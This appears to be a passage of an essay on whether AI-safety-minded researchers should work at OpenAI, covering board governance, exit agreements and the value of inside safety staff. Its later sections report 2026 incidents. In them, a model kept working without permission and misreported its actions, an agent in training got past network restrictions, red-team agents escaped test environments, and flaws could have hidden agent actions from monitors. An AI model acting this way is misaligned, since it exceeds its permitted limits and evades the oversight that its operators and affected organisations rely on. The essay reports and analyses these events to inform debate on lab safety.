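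In his main example, someone raised OpenAI's nondisparagement agreements with Karnofsky in 2022. Karnofsky replied, "I don't know whether OpenAI uses nondisparagement agreements; I haven't signed one." *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* reports that Karnofsky later confirmed he had not signed one, but also that OpenAI had been using the agreements since at least 2017, the year he joined the board.

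One commenter suggested that Karnofsky might be avoiding the question. If he was being frank, his answer is a bigger problem for the reasoning behind his board seat, because he had helped to oversee OpenAI's governance for about four years without learning about a contract that the company used to keep its critics quiet. Directors don't usually read exit papers, and he had left the board by the time of the exchange. Still, as Wei Dai noted, he could have asked his contacts at OpenAI or the effective altruist who was then a director. That would have taken one email, and the answer might have reached the public two years before Kelsey Piper's report.

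Karnofsky gave up the seat in 2021, citing a conflict of interest because Daniela Amodei, by then his wife, had helped to start Anthropic. Helen Toner, who had once worked at Open Philanthropy, joined the board that September. Some forum users assumed that Open Philanthropy had appointed her to a seat it controlled. A commenter who contacted Open Philanthropy found that it had let its claim to the seat lapse when the three-year grant ended, and that nobody outside had noticed. Karnofsky may have recommended Toner, but OpenAI was not obliged to accept her or to replace her with someone similar.

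One reader of Fowler's post thought losing the seat, rather than paying for it, destroyed the deal's value. By this reader's count, about half the board seemed to care about AI safety at the start of 2023, and none of those directors remained a year later.

People were already having much of this argument in November 2023, within days of the board crisis. Wei Dai asked on the EA Forum what lessons people were drawing. In his account, effective altruists had given Altman money and credibility without good reason to trust him so much. They had mostly refrained from criticising OpenAI, and Toner had apologised for mildly criticising it in an academic paper. Then the directors had dismissed Altman without warning. Wei Dai was unsure whether the lesson was that effective altruists should play politics better, that they should play less politics and act more on principle, or that they had simply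 been in a weak position.

A regular LessWrong commenter argued at length that the board had been in a weak position. Altman had co-founded OpenAI, raised its money, invited Open Philanthropy in and helped choose the directors. He had designed the board so that it could dismiss him, and had turned down equity he could easily have taken. In this account, he was sincere in all of this until OpenAI succeeded beyond anything he had imagined, and then he began taking back control. The directors were slow to distrust him because they thought someone who wanted absolute power would be unlikely to give so much of it away.

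Another participant thought the directors could have done much more:

- They could have asked early on why Altman was giving them power, and requested safeguards in case he changed his mind.
- They could have made it a public condition of their support that effective altruists, including those on the board, would be free to criticise OpenAI, and then done so regularly.
- They could have made it company policy that past and present employees were free to criticise OpenAI, so that the public would learn why so many people had left for Anthropic.
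- They could have declined to back Altman at all, and pressed for regulation from outside.

The third proposal, made six months before outsiders learned how the exit agreements worked, would have ruled them out. It is the best evidence for Wei Dai's charge of bad play because it was a specific demand the directors could have made, and it predates the scandal. But its author was also writing after the directors had lost.

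The lesson of the grant depends on which diagnosis is right. If the directors used their power badly, a better-prepared group might succeed at another company, so engagement could still work as a strategy. If they had only the power Altman chose to give them, skill would have helped less, and the more important lesson is Fowler's suspicion of promises that nobody can enforce. The speed of Altman's return favours the second diagnosis, but the directors' failure to explain themselves means the first is still plausible.

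### Who predicted what, and when

One of Fowler's readers asked whether there shouldn't be predictions from before the strategy failed, if it failed in predictable ways. Someone replied that they had argued publicly against the inside game since 2018, expecting it to fail because of bad incentives and conflicts of interest. They offered to look up their old comments and were confident that people at the labs would remember. That may well be true, but dated, written predictions would make it much easier to check.

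Early commentary on OpenAI showed little alarm. MIRI, the institute co-founded by Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known rationalist to warn about AI, told its supporters about OpenAI on the day it launched, 11 December 2015. *OpenAI and other news* (2015) called the launch the "biggest news" of a momentous month and introduced OpenAI as a $1 billion research nonprofit. That same month, the popular rationalist writer Scott Alexander asked in *Should AI Be Open?* whether sharing powerful AI with everyone would be dangerous. Open Philanthropy listed the essay among its sources for its grant to OpenAI. OpenAI later kept its strongest models to itself, so Alexander's early criticism concerned a plan that the company abandoned.

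Ben Hoffman's 2017 objection holds up better. He said people would mistake the grant for a consensus in OpenAI's favour, and Fowler's impression that the grant drew recruits to the company fits that. But his objection was about the grant's effect on outsiders, and he did not predict that OpenAI would neglect safety.

About two years before ChatGPT, Ben Pace, who helps run LessWrong, gave an "obvious reason" to think OpenAI would do harm overall. He said it seemed to be trying to reach AGI as fast as possible, by a different route from DeepMind's, and so might leave the world less time to prepare. The warning was a good one, but in the same discussion Pace was glad that Christiano and another safety researcher, Chris Olah, had more money to work with at OpenAI than they would have had elsewhere.

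The warnings became much sharper in 2021, after the group that founded Anthropic had left. *Why aren't you freaking out about OpenAI*, posted on the EA Forum that year, quoted Yudkowsky's opinion that OpenAI's launch had "trashed humanity's chances of survival". He was judging the launch in retrospect, but he did so well before ChatGPT and three years before the Superalignment team broke up. The post asked effective altruists whether they trusted Karnofsky's board seat to hold everything together while the safety researchers left. Commenters pointed out that Toner seemed to have replaced him.

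The post also quoted Alexander Berger, who co-led the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. He had relayed the physicist Michael Nielsen's view that one of the biggest effects of effective altruists' fears about AI had been to bring about DeepMind and OpenAI and speed up the field. Berger did not endorse the idea, but said he had not seen the movement grapple with it.

Someone who had left OpenAI for DeepMind in 2019 replied to the post that people with inside experience and a bad impression felt unable to speak freely. In another discussion, apparently from 2022, a LessWrong commenter worried that OpenAI's nondisparagement agreements would keep well-informed critics quiet, and warned readers not to be reassured by the lack of complaints. So at least some outsiders knew about these agreements before the threat to equity became public.

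A 2023 forecast about OpenAI's compute pledge did well. When OpenAI announced the Superalignment team, one EA Forum user thought the pledge meant that the 2017 grant had paid off. Another replied that a fifth of OpenAI's 2023 compute would be a tiny fraction of what it had in 2027, since the compute used to train AI models was growing about 4.2-fold a year. If OpenAI's total grew at that rate, the promised compute would fall from 20% to 0.06% of the total after four years.

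The other came from a defender of the grant on 18 November 2023, the day after the board dismissed Altman. The writer said the deal "still seems like a good bet" but feared that Altman and Greg Brockman would either found a less careful company or return to OpenAI and remove the safety-minded directors. Altman returned within days, and OpenAI got a new board.

This record makes a stronger case that the problems were foreseeable in 2022 than in 2017. In 2017 the published objections were mostly about endorsement and openness, and a reasonable person could have read them and still made the grant. By the end of 2021 critics had put the main worries in writing, a large group of safety researchers had left, and Open Philanthropy no longer had a claim on the board seat. Someone who recommended OpenAI without reservation in 2022 therefore has more to explain than someone who did so in 2017. Even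 this judgment gives the critics some benefit of hindsight, because readers forget the warnings that didn't come true.

The events also vindicated particular people rather than the rationalists as a group. MIRI had welcomed OpenAI's launch, Pace saw good in its safety hiring, and the LessWrong commenter who defended the directors still believed in 2023 that Altman had begun in good faith.

### Treating the labs as adversaries

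Some people drew the harder conclusion that those who fear AI should treat the labs as opponents rather than difficult partners. Before the scandal, *Why aren't you freaking out about OpenAI* had already suggested that anyone really serious might organise Microsoft's employees to cut off OpenAI's money and computing power, or persuade other AI organisations not to hire people who stayed at OpenAI in non-safety jobs. It did not advocate these steps but asked why nobody else was doing so.

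After the departures of 2024, an EA Forum post argued that OpenAI had "defected" by recruiting researchers on the promise of safe AGI and then pushing them out. According to the post, safety researchers had held back from criticism because they hoped to improve the company from within, and with that hope gone they had no reason to protect its goodwill. The post called for public criticism, demonstrations of model failures, lawsuits and complaints to state attorneys general, but advised against smear campaigns because OpenAI could outspend its critics. It also predicted that OpenAI would fail if its opponents worked together, because the company needed new investment about every ten months. That prediction now looks wrong, as OpenAI was preparing to list its shares by June 2026.

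Legal pressure achieved something that the nonprofit's own directors could not. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a restructuring that would have sidelined its nonprofit board. Two state attorneys general blocked the plan in 2025, although the company later restructured in another form. The attorneys general had the legal power to do this only because OpenAI's founders had given it a charitable mission, so the method won't work against an ordinary company.

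*How to think about enemies* makes the general case, using the environmental group Greenpeace as its example. Greenpeace actively fights nuclear power and carbon offsets, so the post argues that people who favour these should see that it is working against them and stop making excuses for it. The post recommends being quicker to call others enemies while staying polite and professional with them.

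In the comments the author applied this to AI, writing that rationalists had repeatedly helped DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic while feeling uneasy about all three. The author thought it was foreseeable that Christiano's safety research at OpenAI would help to produce ChatGPT, because a company racing to build AGI will use whatever its safety staff discover. In the author's view, this would have been easier to notice if people had seen the company as an enemy.

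One critic replied that LessWrong's attitude to OpenAI had been mixed to negative, and that advising someone to take a job there was different from supporting the company. The critic might have agreed to a more negative view of OpenAI, but objected to lowering the standard of evidence for accusations. The critic thought that nearly every group that argues about politics is already too careless in criticising its opponents, and that careful criticism does more damage. The exit agreements are a good example, since Piper had the documents and OpenAI changed its terms within a week of her first report.

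*Promoting enmity and bad vibes around AI safety* raises a different objection, that hostility can itself lead to conflict and then to catastrophe. It acknowledges that the benefits of open discussion may outweigh this risk, and that it is hard to judge how much hostility any one statement creates. The danger is easiest to see when two companies or governments race because neither trusts the other. It is less clear that criticising one company's contracts has a similar effect.

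Treating labs as adversaries would also make them less likely to share records with outside groups. OpenAI opened its records to METR and Redwood Research after the Hugging Face attack, and a company would be less willing to do that for a declared enemy. Hostility towards everyone at a lab would alienate employees like Jasmine Wang, who shared the critics' worries.

But if OpenAI's stated reasons for dismissing Wang and two colleagues were a pretext, as the three say, the company was already treating them as adversaries. A commenter on LessWrong recalled hearing a similar message from people at OpenAI about a year before the 2024 scandal. They had said there was no real hope of changing the culture, so the commenter shouldn't bother trying. People the commenter had met at the other labs weren't optimistic about culture either, and put more effort into developing standards that governments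 might turn into law.

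## The case that safety staff inside a lab still matter

Someone can accept every criticism of OpenAI and still want people who fear an AI catastrophe to work there, because they think a careless company needs careful employees more than a careful one does. In an EA Forum discussion of the May 2024 departures, one person asked whether OpenAI should have more or fewer safety-conscious staff if it had "gone somewhat off the rails", and leaned towards more.

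Another participant replied that the people who quit had surely taken this into account, which made their decision "quite alarming". Someone else asked whether this meant they should all have stayed. One answer was that perhaps they should have, but a person who is burnt out or can't bear to support the company may be better off leaving. Quitting in protest can also push a company to change.

Employees who worry about AI could help by doing safety research, influencing decisions, filling a post that would otherwise go to someone indifferent, warning the public, or using resignation as leverage. These approaches require very different amounts of power, and OpenAI's record in 2024 was much better for some than for others.

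### The replacement argument

If a worried researcher turns down a job at OpenAI, the company will usually hire somebody else. So the researcher's effect depends on the difference between the two people, minus any harm the researcher does by helping the lab:

net effect = your influence − influence of the person hired instead − capability progress you add − credibility you lend

The invented figures below show how easily the answer changes sign. One point stands for a one-in-a-million cut in the chance of catastrophe.

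| | Supporter's figures | Critic's figures |
|---|---|---|
| Your influence | 10 | 4 |
| Influence of the person hired instead | 2 | 3 |
| Capability progress you add | 1 | 1 |
| Credibility you lend | 2 | 2 |
| Net effect | +5 | −2 |

The supporter and the critic agree about the harm but have different jobs in mind. The supporter imagines one that would otherwise go to someone who doesn't think much about catastrophe, while the critic imagines a junior post with little power and a rival candidate who is nearly as worried about AI.

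The critic's picture of the rival candidate has some support. When someone on LessWrong proposed getting more people who shared the community's values onto the safety teams at OpenAI and DeepMind, another user replied that those teams already consisted almost entirely of such people but lacked influence. Someone defending the proposer thought the teams were short of talent rather than money, so a new recruit would make them larger. If the job would otherwise stay unfilled, there is no rival's influence to subtract, and the critic's total rises from −2 to +1.

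The two harms also need comparing with what the replacement would do. If the replacement would write the same code and help the company's publicity just as much, neither harm counts against the worried researcher. A critic who thinks the researcher does more harm than good therefore has to argue that the researcher is unusually useful to the lab, or that hiring somebody known to fear AI is unusually good for its reputation.

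A positive total isn't enough reason to take the job. A researcher who would contribute 5 points at OpenAI and 6 at an independent organisation should choose the independent organisation.

Capability progress can do harm by leaving everyone else less time. One LessWrong commenter challenged people considering jobs at Anthropic to suppose that nonprofits, given enough time, have an 80% chance of working out how to control AI much smarter than people. By the commenter's calculation, an employee who raises Anthropic's chance by 0.01 percentage points does net harm if their work also speeds up AI enough to lower the nonprofits' chance by 0.0025 points.

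The threshold is correct if Anthropic's chance of success is about 20% and one group's success would be enough. The employee's contribution then matters only when the nonprofits fail (20% of cases), and the nonprofits' loss matters only when Anthropic fails (80% of cases). Each effect comes to 0.002 points.

The person arguing the other side objected that the argument depended on beliefs most people worried about AI don't hold. If the nonprofits' chance of success is 5% instead of 80%, the employee can reduce it by nearly five times as much before doing net harm. The sceptic also thought the labs were only pretending to work on controlling advanced AI, while the other person believed success would look much like ordinary AI engineering, which labs are good at.

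The 2024 departures gave prospective applicants reasons both for and against joining OpenAI. One LessWrong user argued that each person who cares about safety has a better reason to join when few others are willing to. Another replied that low-level staff had almost no ability to improve anything and that their presence helped the company with safety-washing.

With fewer colleagues looking for problems after the departures, a new safety researcher may find more that others have missed, but the company may also be less willing to act on them. Suppose that before the departures a new researcher would have found missed problems worth 4 points and the company would have acted on half of them, for a gain of 2. Afterwards, the researcher might find 10 points' worth but see the company act on only a fifth, for the same gain. The departures make OpenAI a better place for a worried researcher only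 if the amount of neglected work grows by a larger factor than the company's willingness to act on it falls.

### What credibility costs

The credibility a lab gains is the hardest effect to measure, and the lab can gain it without anyone being insincere. The discussion of Remmelt's essay against doing safety research at the labs included a question to 80,000 Hours, from his side of the argument, about the "halo effect". If an organisation known for wanting people to do good recommends jobs at a lab, some of its good name passes to the lab. The questioner asked whether having people worried about safety inside the lab justified that.

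In August 2022, when most outsiders still knew little about OpenAI, Jacob Hilton published a defence of the company against what he saw as common misconceptions. One reader compared it to the tobacco company Philip Morris claiming to work towards a "smoke-free future". Another thought the comparison overstated, because Hilton was less likely to be deceiving people on purpose, but agreed that the post had much the same effect as safety-washing. Hilton later joined the former employees who opposed OpenAI's restructuring.

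An insider can take back some of the credibility they gave a lab by leaving and explaining why. When Jan Leike resigned, his criticism carried weight because he had led the team that OpenAI advertised as its answer to the danger. But the exit agreements made it expensive to withdraw support publicly, so until May 2024 OpenAI could often still benefit from having hired someone who had since lost confidence in it.

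### Ten people on the inside

The best-known defence of having a few worried employees at a bad company came eight months after the scandal. In *Ten people on the inside*, Shlegeris (2025) imagined a company in a great hurry that occasionally talks about the risks of AGI but doesn't take seriously the possibility that its own AI will turn against it. About ten of its employees do take this seriously, and he concluded that "ten is much better than zero".

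Shlegeris thought that many startups let staff do things that seem useful to them, and that ten thoughtful people could use this freedom to reduce the danger substantially. He was not counting on them to win arguments with the leadership, because they have little political capital and can only make it easier for the company to let them work than to fire them. Anything they introduce must therefore use few resources and hardly bother their colleagues, who will get rid of whatever slows them down.

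He also gave the ten a job that outsiders can't do, which is to bring outside research into the company. There will be many more worried people outside the company than inside it, so outsiders can do much of that research. He suggested that if the careless company is clearly ahead of its rivals, more responsible labs should perhaps concentrate on research that the careless company could adopt. If several companies are level, worried staff at the careless one should concentrate on stopping it from causing a catastrophe and leave research for the common good to people elsewhere.

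Readers of *Ten people on the inside* doubted that the ten would get even this much. Shlegeris had imagined them having 3% of the company's compute. A commenter who had persuaded him to raise the figure said that ten people among about 1,000 researchers would naturally get 1%, but could probably get more by proposing things that other teams also found useful. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, expected about 0.3%, because the company would value their work less than other research.

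OpenAI's record supports the lower figures. The Superalignment team had a public promise of compute and was co-led by the chief scientist. It still had about 25 people after its leaders resigned, which was between 1.5% and 3% of OpenAI's staff and a larger share of its researchers. Yet the New Yorker's sources said the team received 1% to 2% of the compute, much of it on the oldest chips. A team of ten with no such promise or famous leader would probably do worse.

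Shah thought useful work was possible with 0.3% of the compute, so he didn't see compute as the main problem. His main objection was that there are "approximately zero" useful measures that don't make someone's job harder. Even getting information means bothering people on other teams. The largest exception he could imagine was reviewing, after the fact, what the company's own AI had done internally, which might inconvenience only a few people. Another reader agreed, saying that staff in a hurry won't touch something that works unless the benefit outweighs the risk of breaking it.

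Several comments described other ways the company could make the ten irrelevant. It might stop teams from sharing information, or move its most important project to a small trusted group. It might also conclude that people who worry about AI keep causing trouble, and stop hiring them.

Shah and another commenter agreed that ten carefully chosen safety researchers might achieve something but ten picked at random probably wouldn't. The commenter who had argued for 3% accepted that some of them would need unusual drive and political skill. This narrows Shlegeris's claim considerably. It supports a worried person with political skill joining a careless lab, but it is a much weaker argument for sending everyone who is good at machine learning.

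### Safety research inside the lab

Safety research at a lab could be useful even if it doesn't change the leaders' minds. When someone asked on LessWrong whether alignment researchers should still apply to OpenAI, one commenter gave two reasons for wanting strong teams there. The first was that the world might fail to control AI because people do a poor job under pressure, even though the problem is solvable, and teams with practice on the best models would do better. The second was that if the problem needs big new ideas, the same teams would help test them and get the company to adopt them.

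Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI researchers working on AGI safety had developed techniques that help keep today's models from using racist language, writing malware or explaining how to make biological weapons. This is evidence that their work reached products, which sceptics doubt. But techniques that make a model pleasant and reliable also make it easier to sell, so some of this success should count as capability progress in the replacement calculation.

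The events of 2024 were worse for research on future systems. OpenAI refused the Superalignment team much of the compute it asked for, then disbanded the team. If Daniel Kokotajlo was right about the chilling effect on publishing work about AGI risks, the remaining research also became harder to share with other labs. A company can slow the publication of its staff's safety ideas, though it can hardly stop others from using them once they are published.

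A commenter who was otherwise very hostile to OpenAI thought it might pay for theoretical work that helped other people or that it could follow with little sacrifice, but she didn't think it would stop production for safety reasons. She gave less than a 5% chance that OpenAI would slow production by 20% or more to reduce extinction risk, and believed frontier labs needed to be ready to slow down by more than that.

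### Changing decisions

The public record of 2024 contains few decisions that safety staff changed. OpenAI turned down the Superalignment team's requests for compute even though Ilya Sutskever and Leike led the team. Leike said in his resignation posts that the field was "long overdue in getting incredibly serious" about the implications of AGI (Fortune, 2024). He had held one of the most senior safety jobs in the industry, and a new recruit was unlikely to get the leadership to act on this if he could not.

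The record probably makes insiders look less influential than they were. Journalists write about a safety researcher who loses an argument and resigns, but they rarely hear about one who persuades a manager to run another test or delay a release by a week. So the lack of reported successes is only weak evidence that there weren't any. The broken compute pledge is stronger evidence that insiders lacked influence, because OpenAI had made the pledge publicly and several sources agreed about what happened next.

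The hostile commenter described how an employee can lose influence without any open defeat. She compared an employer to someone who stands too close and steps forward whenever you step back, so that you have to fight, put up with it or leave. An employee who starts by asking how much a project will help safety may end up asking only whether it could ever help. She also wondered how many times an entry-level engineer could say no before being fired.

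People may not notice this happening to them. She had a friend at OpenAI who concluded, after a lot of thought, that the work was good for alignment. Within a few months of quitting, the friend was aghast at concerns that had once seemed easy to dismiss. One friend's story is weak evidence, but it comes from someone comparing their own views before and after leaving.

Other critics suspect that people reach convenient conclusions before they join. The sceptic in the argument about nonprofits said researchers have a motive to believe that ordinary AI engineering will solve the problem, because then they can take enjoyable, prestigious and well-paid jobs without guilt. The other side answered that theoretical researchers have a motive too, since their view lets them take a pleasant job at a nonprofit and avoid competing with the best engineers. The labs pay far more, so the pressure there is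 probably stronger, but that doesn't show which researchers are mistaken.

### Warning the public

In 2024, insiders did best at getting information to the public. The public learned about the exit agreements, which Holden Karnofsky had missed while on OpenAI's board, because Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign and someone gave the papers to the journalist Kelsey Piper. The details of the broken compute pledge also came from people with inside knowledge of the Superalignment team.

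Hundreds of people had probably signed OpenAI's exit agreement before Kokotajlo refused. He risked most of his family's wealth because he expected to want to criticise OpenAI about AGI. An employee without his concerns about AGI would have had little reason to give up the money, so if someone else had held his job, the terms might well have stayed secret for longer.

Warning the public also takes much less power than changing a lab's decision. Kokotajlo wasn't an executive, and he didn't need a manager to agree with him. Critics who say junior staff can't influence a lab mostly mean influence over its decisions, so their objection hardly applies to someone who learns an important fact and later reveals it.

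A sceptic could reply that the revelations were mainly about how OpenAI treated its own staff, and that without a Superalignment team, OpenAI would have had no promise of compute to break. That seems right about the compute, although outsiders did learn from the broken promise how far to trust the company's later ones. But the exit agreements affected all departing staff, whether or not they cared about safety.

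The main limit on this kind of influence is that an employee who speaks out usually has to leave or expects to be fired, and then loses access to new inside information. Someone on LessWrong suggested that worried staff should also consider leaking anonymously, which might preserve their access for longer. But leaks are harder for readers to check, and a company that fears them will tell its safety staff less.

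### Resignation as leverage

After Leike resigned, OpenAI's leaders published a reply and set up a safety committee, but they did not restore the Superalignment team. So the resignations of the team's two leaders got the company to respond but seem to have achieved very little of what Leike wanted.

OpenAI changed its exit agreements quickly. Someone in touch with several former employees thought it had probably done so because current employees were angry. That explanation makes sense, because a company can't use concessions to keep a researcher who has already left, but it can still lose colleagues who see how it treats those who leave. In November 2023, staff had shown how strong this pressure could be when they used it to bring Altman back.

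The people who quit in 2024 may not have been trying to use leverage. Shlegeris wrote in the comments on his essay that he had talked to many people who left leading AI companies because they thought their employers were not careful enough. He said most had left mainly because they found the work very unpleasant and expected to do better research elsewhere, and most had not criticised the companies directly afterwards. Depending on their skills, he usually advised such people to stay if the company had few safety staff. He didn't give this advice about Anthropic, where he thought there were already many people who would try to introduce reasonable safety measures.

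Another commenter thought the leavers had been less quiet, and counted about six who criticised OpenAI's attitude to risk when they announced their departure. They included Kokotajlo, William Saunders, Miles Brundage, Richard Ngo and Steven Adler. Others doubted that Brundage and Ngo had resigned over safety policies.

One reply came from a former employee, apparently Ngo himself. He said that the untrustworthiness of OpenAI's leaders was a significant reason he left, but that bad safety policies were not. If they had been, he said, he would have tried harder to find out what security measures OpenAI had and raised specific objections before leaving. He thought it was very hard to know which safety policies a lab should adopt, and that many of the policies he and other safety people had pushed for were mostly for show.

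His resignation message supports this account. Transformer's *Yet another AI safety researcher has left OpenAI* reported that he still had "a lot of unanswered questions" about the past year, which had weakened his confidence that his work there would do good in the long run. He joined in 2021 and announced his departure in November 2024, a year after the board crisis.

Ngo's account complicates the idea that inside staff were pressing for known improvements and lost. He wanted better security, but he suggests that in other areas the staff were unsure what to ask for. His account also shows that trust matters to inside influence, which the replacement calculation leaves out. A researcher who can't tell what the leadership will do with a result can't estimate how much good the research will do.

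The people who quit knew more about their own influence than anyone outside, so their decisions deserve some weight. But someone might leave because they could do more good elsewhere, or could no longer bear to work there, even if OpenAI was worse off without them. The people who stayed had inside knowledge too. By Kokotajlo's count, about 16 of the original 30 were still there in August 2024. Some may have stayed for the money, and some may have left out of exhaustion, so neither group's choice is conclusive.

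### A 40% chance that everyone should have left

yams, Jones and colleagues (2024) published *Talent Needs in Technical AI Safety* on LessWrong on 24 May 2024, and the discussion below it turned to whether anyone should still work at OpenAI. Raymond Arnold, who helps run the site, gave a forecast. He was about 40% confident that in four years he would think it had clearly been right for alignment researchers to stop working there completely.

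He thought he was much more likely to keep supporting a weaker rule, under which people should by default treat OpenAI as a manipulative adversary and not work there without a concrete plan for doing more good than harm. They should be sceptical even of a good plan, because a great deal of skilled effort at the company pushes the other way. He would not give OpenAI free help, such as invitations to effective altruism conferences or job fairs.

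Arnold still didn't want to cut all ties, because he expected stopping OpenAI from doing something disastrous to eventually require its cooperation. He thought people should tell the company what would make them more willing to work with it, though he saw no obvious way to restore trust.

His forecast is less extreme than it may sound, since he left a 60% chance that a total withdrawal would not look clearly right. "Clearly right" is also a demanding standard, because someone could think withdrawal was right on balance but not clearly so. The four years run until May 2028.

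In 2023, before the scandal, Arnold asked in *“Carefully Bootstrapped Alignment” is organizationally hard* whether a company could speed up its research for now and "pause later" without a plan for stopping that its employees understood and supported. He also asked whether staff would actually follow the company's safety processes. OpenAI gave partial answers to both questions in 2026.

### The model OpenAI did not release

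In late September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* credited the company's safety team with finding that the model sometimes continued a task without asking permission and used outside tools when that was unsafe. The model also failed to tell users accurately what it had done. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

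The decision had a commercial cost. Rai (2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the company had planned to put the model into ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex, and that the news came just before its conference for software developers. The new model was also better in some ways. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, it was less likely to give up before finishing a task, and Jain said it was difficult to balance this persistence against staying within permitted limits.

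The safety staff's role is easier to see here than in most decisions because they ran the tests, found the problem and explained the result to the press. But there is no account of who recommended shelving the model, who objected and who made the final decision. Without one, a simpler explanation could be that a model that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work is a bad product, and companies that want to give it real tasks would soon complain. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* also placed the decision in a difficult period, after several disclosures about OpenAI's agents entering systems they should not have.

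Suppose OpenAI had a 60% chance of shelving such a model if its safety staff had real influence over releases, and a 30% chance if they had none and the company was protecting its products and reputation. Shelving the model would then have a likelihood ratio of 2, and would raise a 50% belief that the staff had influence to about 67%. This is useful evidence, particularly because OpenAI had just placed its safety organisation under a research leader and critics expected the organisation to lose authority.

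But Jain also said that OpenAI's bar is particularly high for models it releases to users. The incidents that alarmed people most in 2026 happened during internal training and testing, before any release. Safety staff who can influence what OpenAI releases may not be able to influence what it runs internally.

### The September pause and the incidents before it

An internal incident of this kind led to OpenAI's training pause. On 20 September, an agent in training that was supposed to work offline found a gap in the network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring system raised the alarm after 15 minutes, and staff stopped the training run about two and a half hours later, according to Mint. The company then paused all training, evaluation and use of tools by its most capable models.

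Monitoring what a company's AI does internally is close to the one measure Shah thought a small group might manage to introduce. OpenAI's system caught the agent quickly, and an outsider couldn't have run it. That is fairly direct evidence that somebody inside had done useful safety work. But ordinary security teams also monitor their networks, so someone might have done this work even if nobody who feared catastrophe had worked there. The delay of more than two hours suggests that responding to the alarm was harder than raising it.

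OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning and the internal use of its frontier models on 1 October, 11 days after it stopped. According to the company's account, quoted in the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, it used teams of agents to attack its own defences during the pause. The agents found previously unknown software flaws that let them escape their test environments, move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI said it repaired these flaws and found no easy way for agents to reach the internet while hiding from its monitors.

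A company that ignored its safety staff would have had little reason to look so hard. But most companies would also stop after a machine they were training broke out of its restrictions, if only for fear of lawsuits. OpenAI has not said who asked for the pause or who decided that 11 days were enough. The pause shows that the company could stop its main research at short notice, which answers part of Arnold's question. It is little evidence of whether the company could stop for months while a competitor caught up.

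An eleven-day delay doesn't refute the commenter who thought OpenAI had less than a 5% chance of slowing production by 20% to reduce the risk of extinction. Eleven days is about 3% of a year, and a 20% slowdown over a year would be about 73 days.

Outside reviewers had also found problems that the staff had missed. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, said that METR and Redwood Research had found several new weaknesses in a pilot review earlier that year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified this.

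In the review, outsiders helped the few people inside, much as Shlegeris, whose own organisation is Redwood, had recommended in his essay. The review also shows why insiders are not enough on their own, since people who design a monitoring system tend to test it against the tricks they have already thought of.

After the attack on Hugging Face in July, OpenAI reviewed its agents' past activity and told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised incidents. Rai reported that one experimental model had accessed an Australian health system's database. OpenAI had safety staff throughout, and they did not prevent these incidents.

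A lab with nobody checking its agents' activity would report no incidents, so a long list partly reflects that someone looked, and not every incident is a failure of the safety staff. The attack on Hugging Face is better evidence against them, since others noticed the damage. Even so, judging their effect would require knowing how many incidents OpenAI would have had without them, which nobody can observe.

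### The employees' petition

Jasmine Wang signed a petition asking the US government to control the pace of AI development. Far more people signed it than work on any safety team. If she was right about the share of frontier lab employees who signed, the labs employ roughly 14,000 to 17,000 people.

There is little evidence that the petition changed any decision. Rai reported that in September Altman and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, both called for slower development. Their staff may have pushed them towards this. The summer's incidents may also have persuaded executives and employees alike, or people may have felt safer signing because their bosses were saying similar things. Testimony from someone present at the executives' discussions would help to separate these explanations. A signature also hurts a company less than a resignation, and the signatories had not threatened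 to leave.

The size of the petition complicates the replacement argument. If about one in ten lab employees is worried enough to ask the government to step in, the person hired instead of a worried applicant is more likely to be worried too, so the applicant makes less difference by joining. But support on that scale also makes collective pressure more credible, because a lab that can replace one unhappy researcher would struggle to replace a tenth of its staff.

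## Whether the lesson applies only to OpenAI

In May 2024, soon after reporters revealed the exit agreements, a LessWrong user asked people who had expected AI companies to behave more reasonably as AGI came closer whether they could still defend that view, perhaps by saying that Altman's position at OpenAI was "just uniquely bad luck". The user had also asked on Twitter why there was so little discussion of safety culture at other labs, and got no relevant reply.

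This question matters to anyone choosing an employer. If OpenAI's leaders caused the problems, a worried researcher could do the same work at Anthropic, but if competition between the labs caused them, Anthropic would probably have them eventually too.

### The case against OpenAI alone

Altman is the most obvious difference between OpenAI and its rivals. Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati have both testified under oath that he told colleagues things that weren't true. By contrast, the directors Bret Taylor and Larry Summers wrote that they had found him "highly forthcoming on all relevant issues" during six months of almost daily contact with the company (Lazzaro, 2024, *AI companies are competing for talent with more than pay packages*). But they had joined the board after the crisis and were responding to an article by two of the directors who had dismissed him.

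OpenAI's board had also lost control of the company. Daniel Kokotajlo told Goldman that the departure of three safety-focused directors after the crisis "sort of sealed the deal" for him, though his worries about the culture had begun earlier. At Anthropic, by contrast, a Long-Term Benefit Trust whose members have no financial stake in the company was due to gain the power to appoint most of the board from late 2024. Lazzaro contrasted this with OpenAI's drift away from its nonprofit beginnings, but noted that nobody knew exactly how the trust would work in practice. A LessWrong user complained that Anthropic hadn't published enough to show that the trust was effective, and asked for the full agreement.

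The third difference is the exit contract. Employers often ask departing staff not to criticise them, but they rarely threaten to take back equity that people have already earned. Someone at OpenAI chose to make that threat, and competition with other labs didn't require it.

### The case against the whole industry

Every frontier lab needs enormous sums for chips, and it raises that money by having models at least as good as its rivals'. Kokotajlo thought this affected what people inside the labs believed. He told Goldman that the views that seem reasonable at a company depend on what most people there think and what their incentives are. So he wasn't surprised that each lab concluded humanity would be better off if that lab won the race, since "that's the conclusion that is incentivized".

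Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune paid for Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI, also invested in Anthropic's first funding round, as did Jaan Tallinn, a Skype cofounder who has long supported work on AI risk. A critic on LessWrong argued that Anthropic would have found it harder to start without them. Someone who appears to be Tallinn replied that prominent AI founders have no trouble raising money, and that Anthropic would probably have taken ordinary venture capital instead. If so, the investors' good intentions made little difference to whether the company existed, which fits the view that the incentives are stronger than the individuals.

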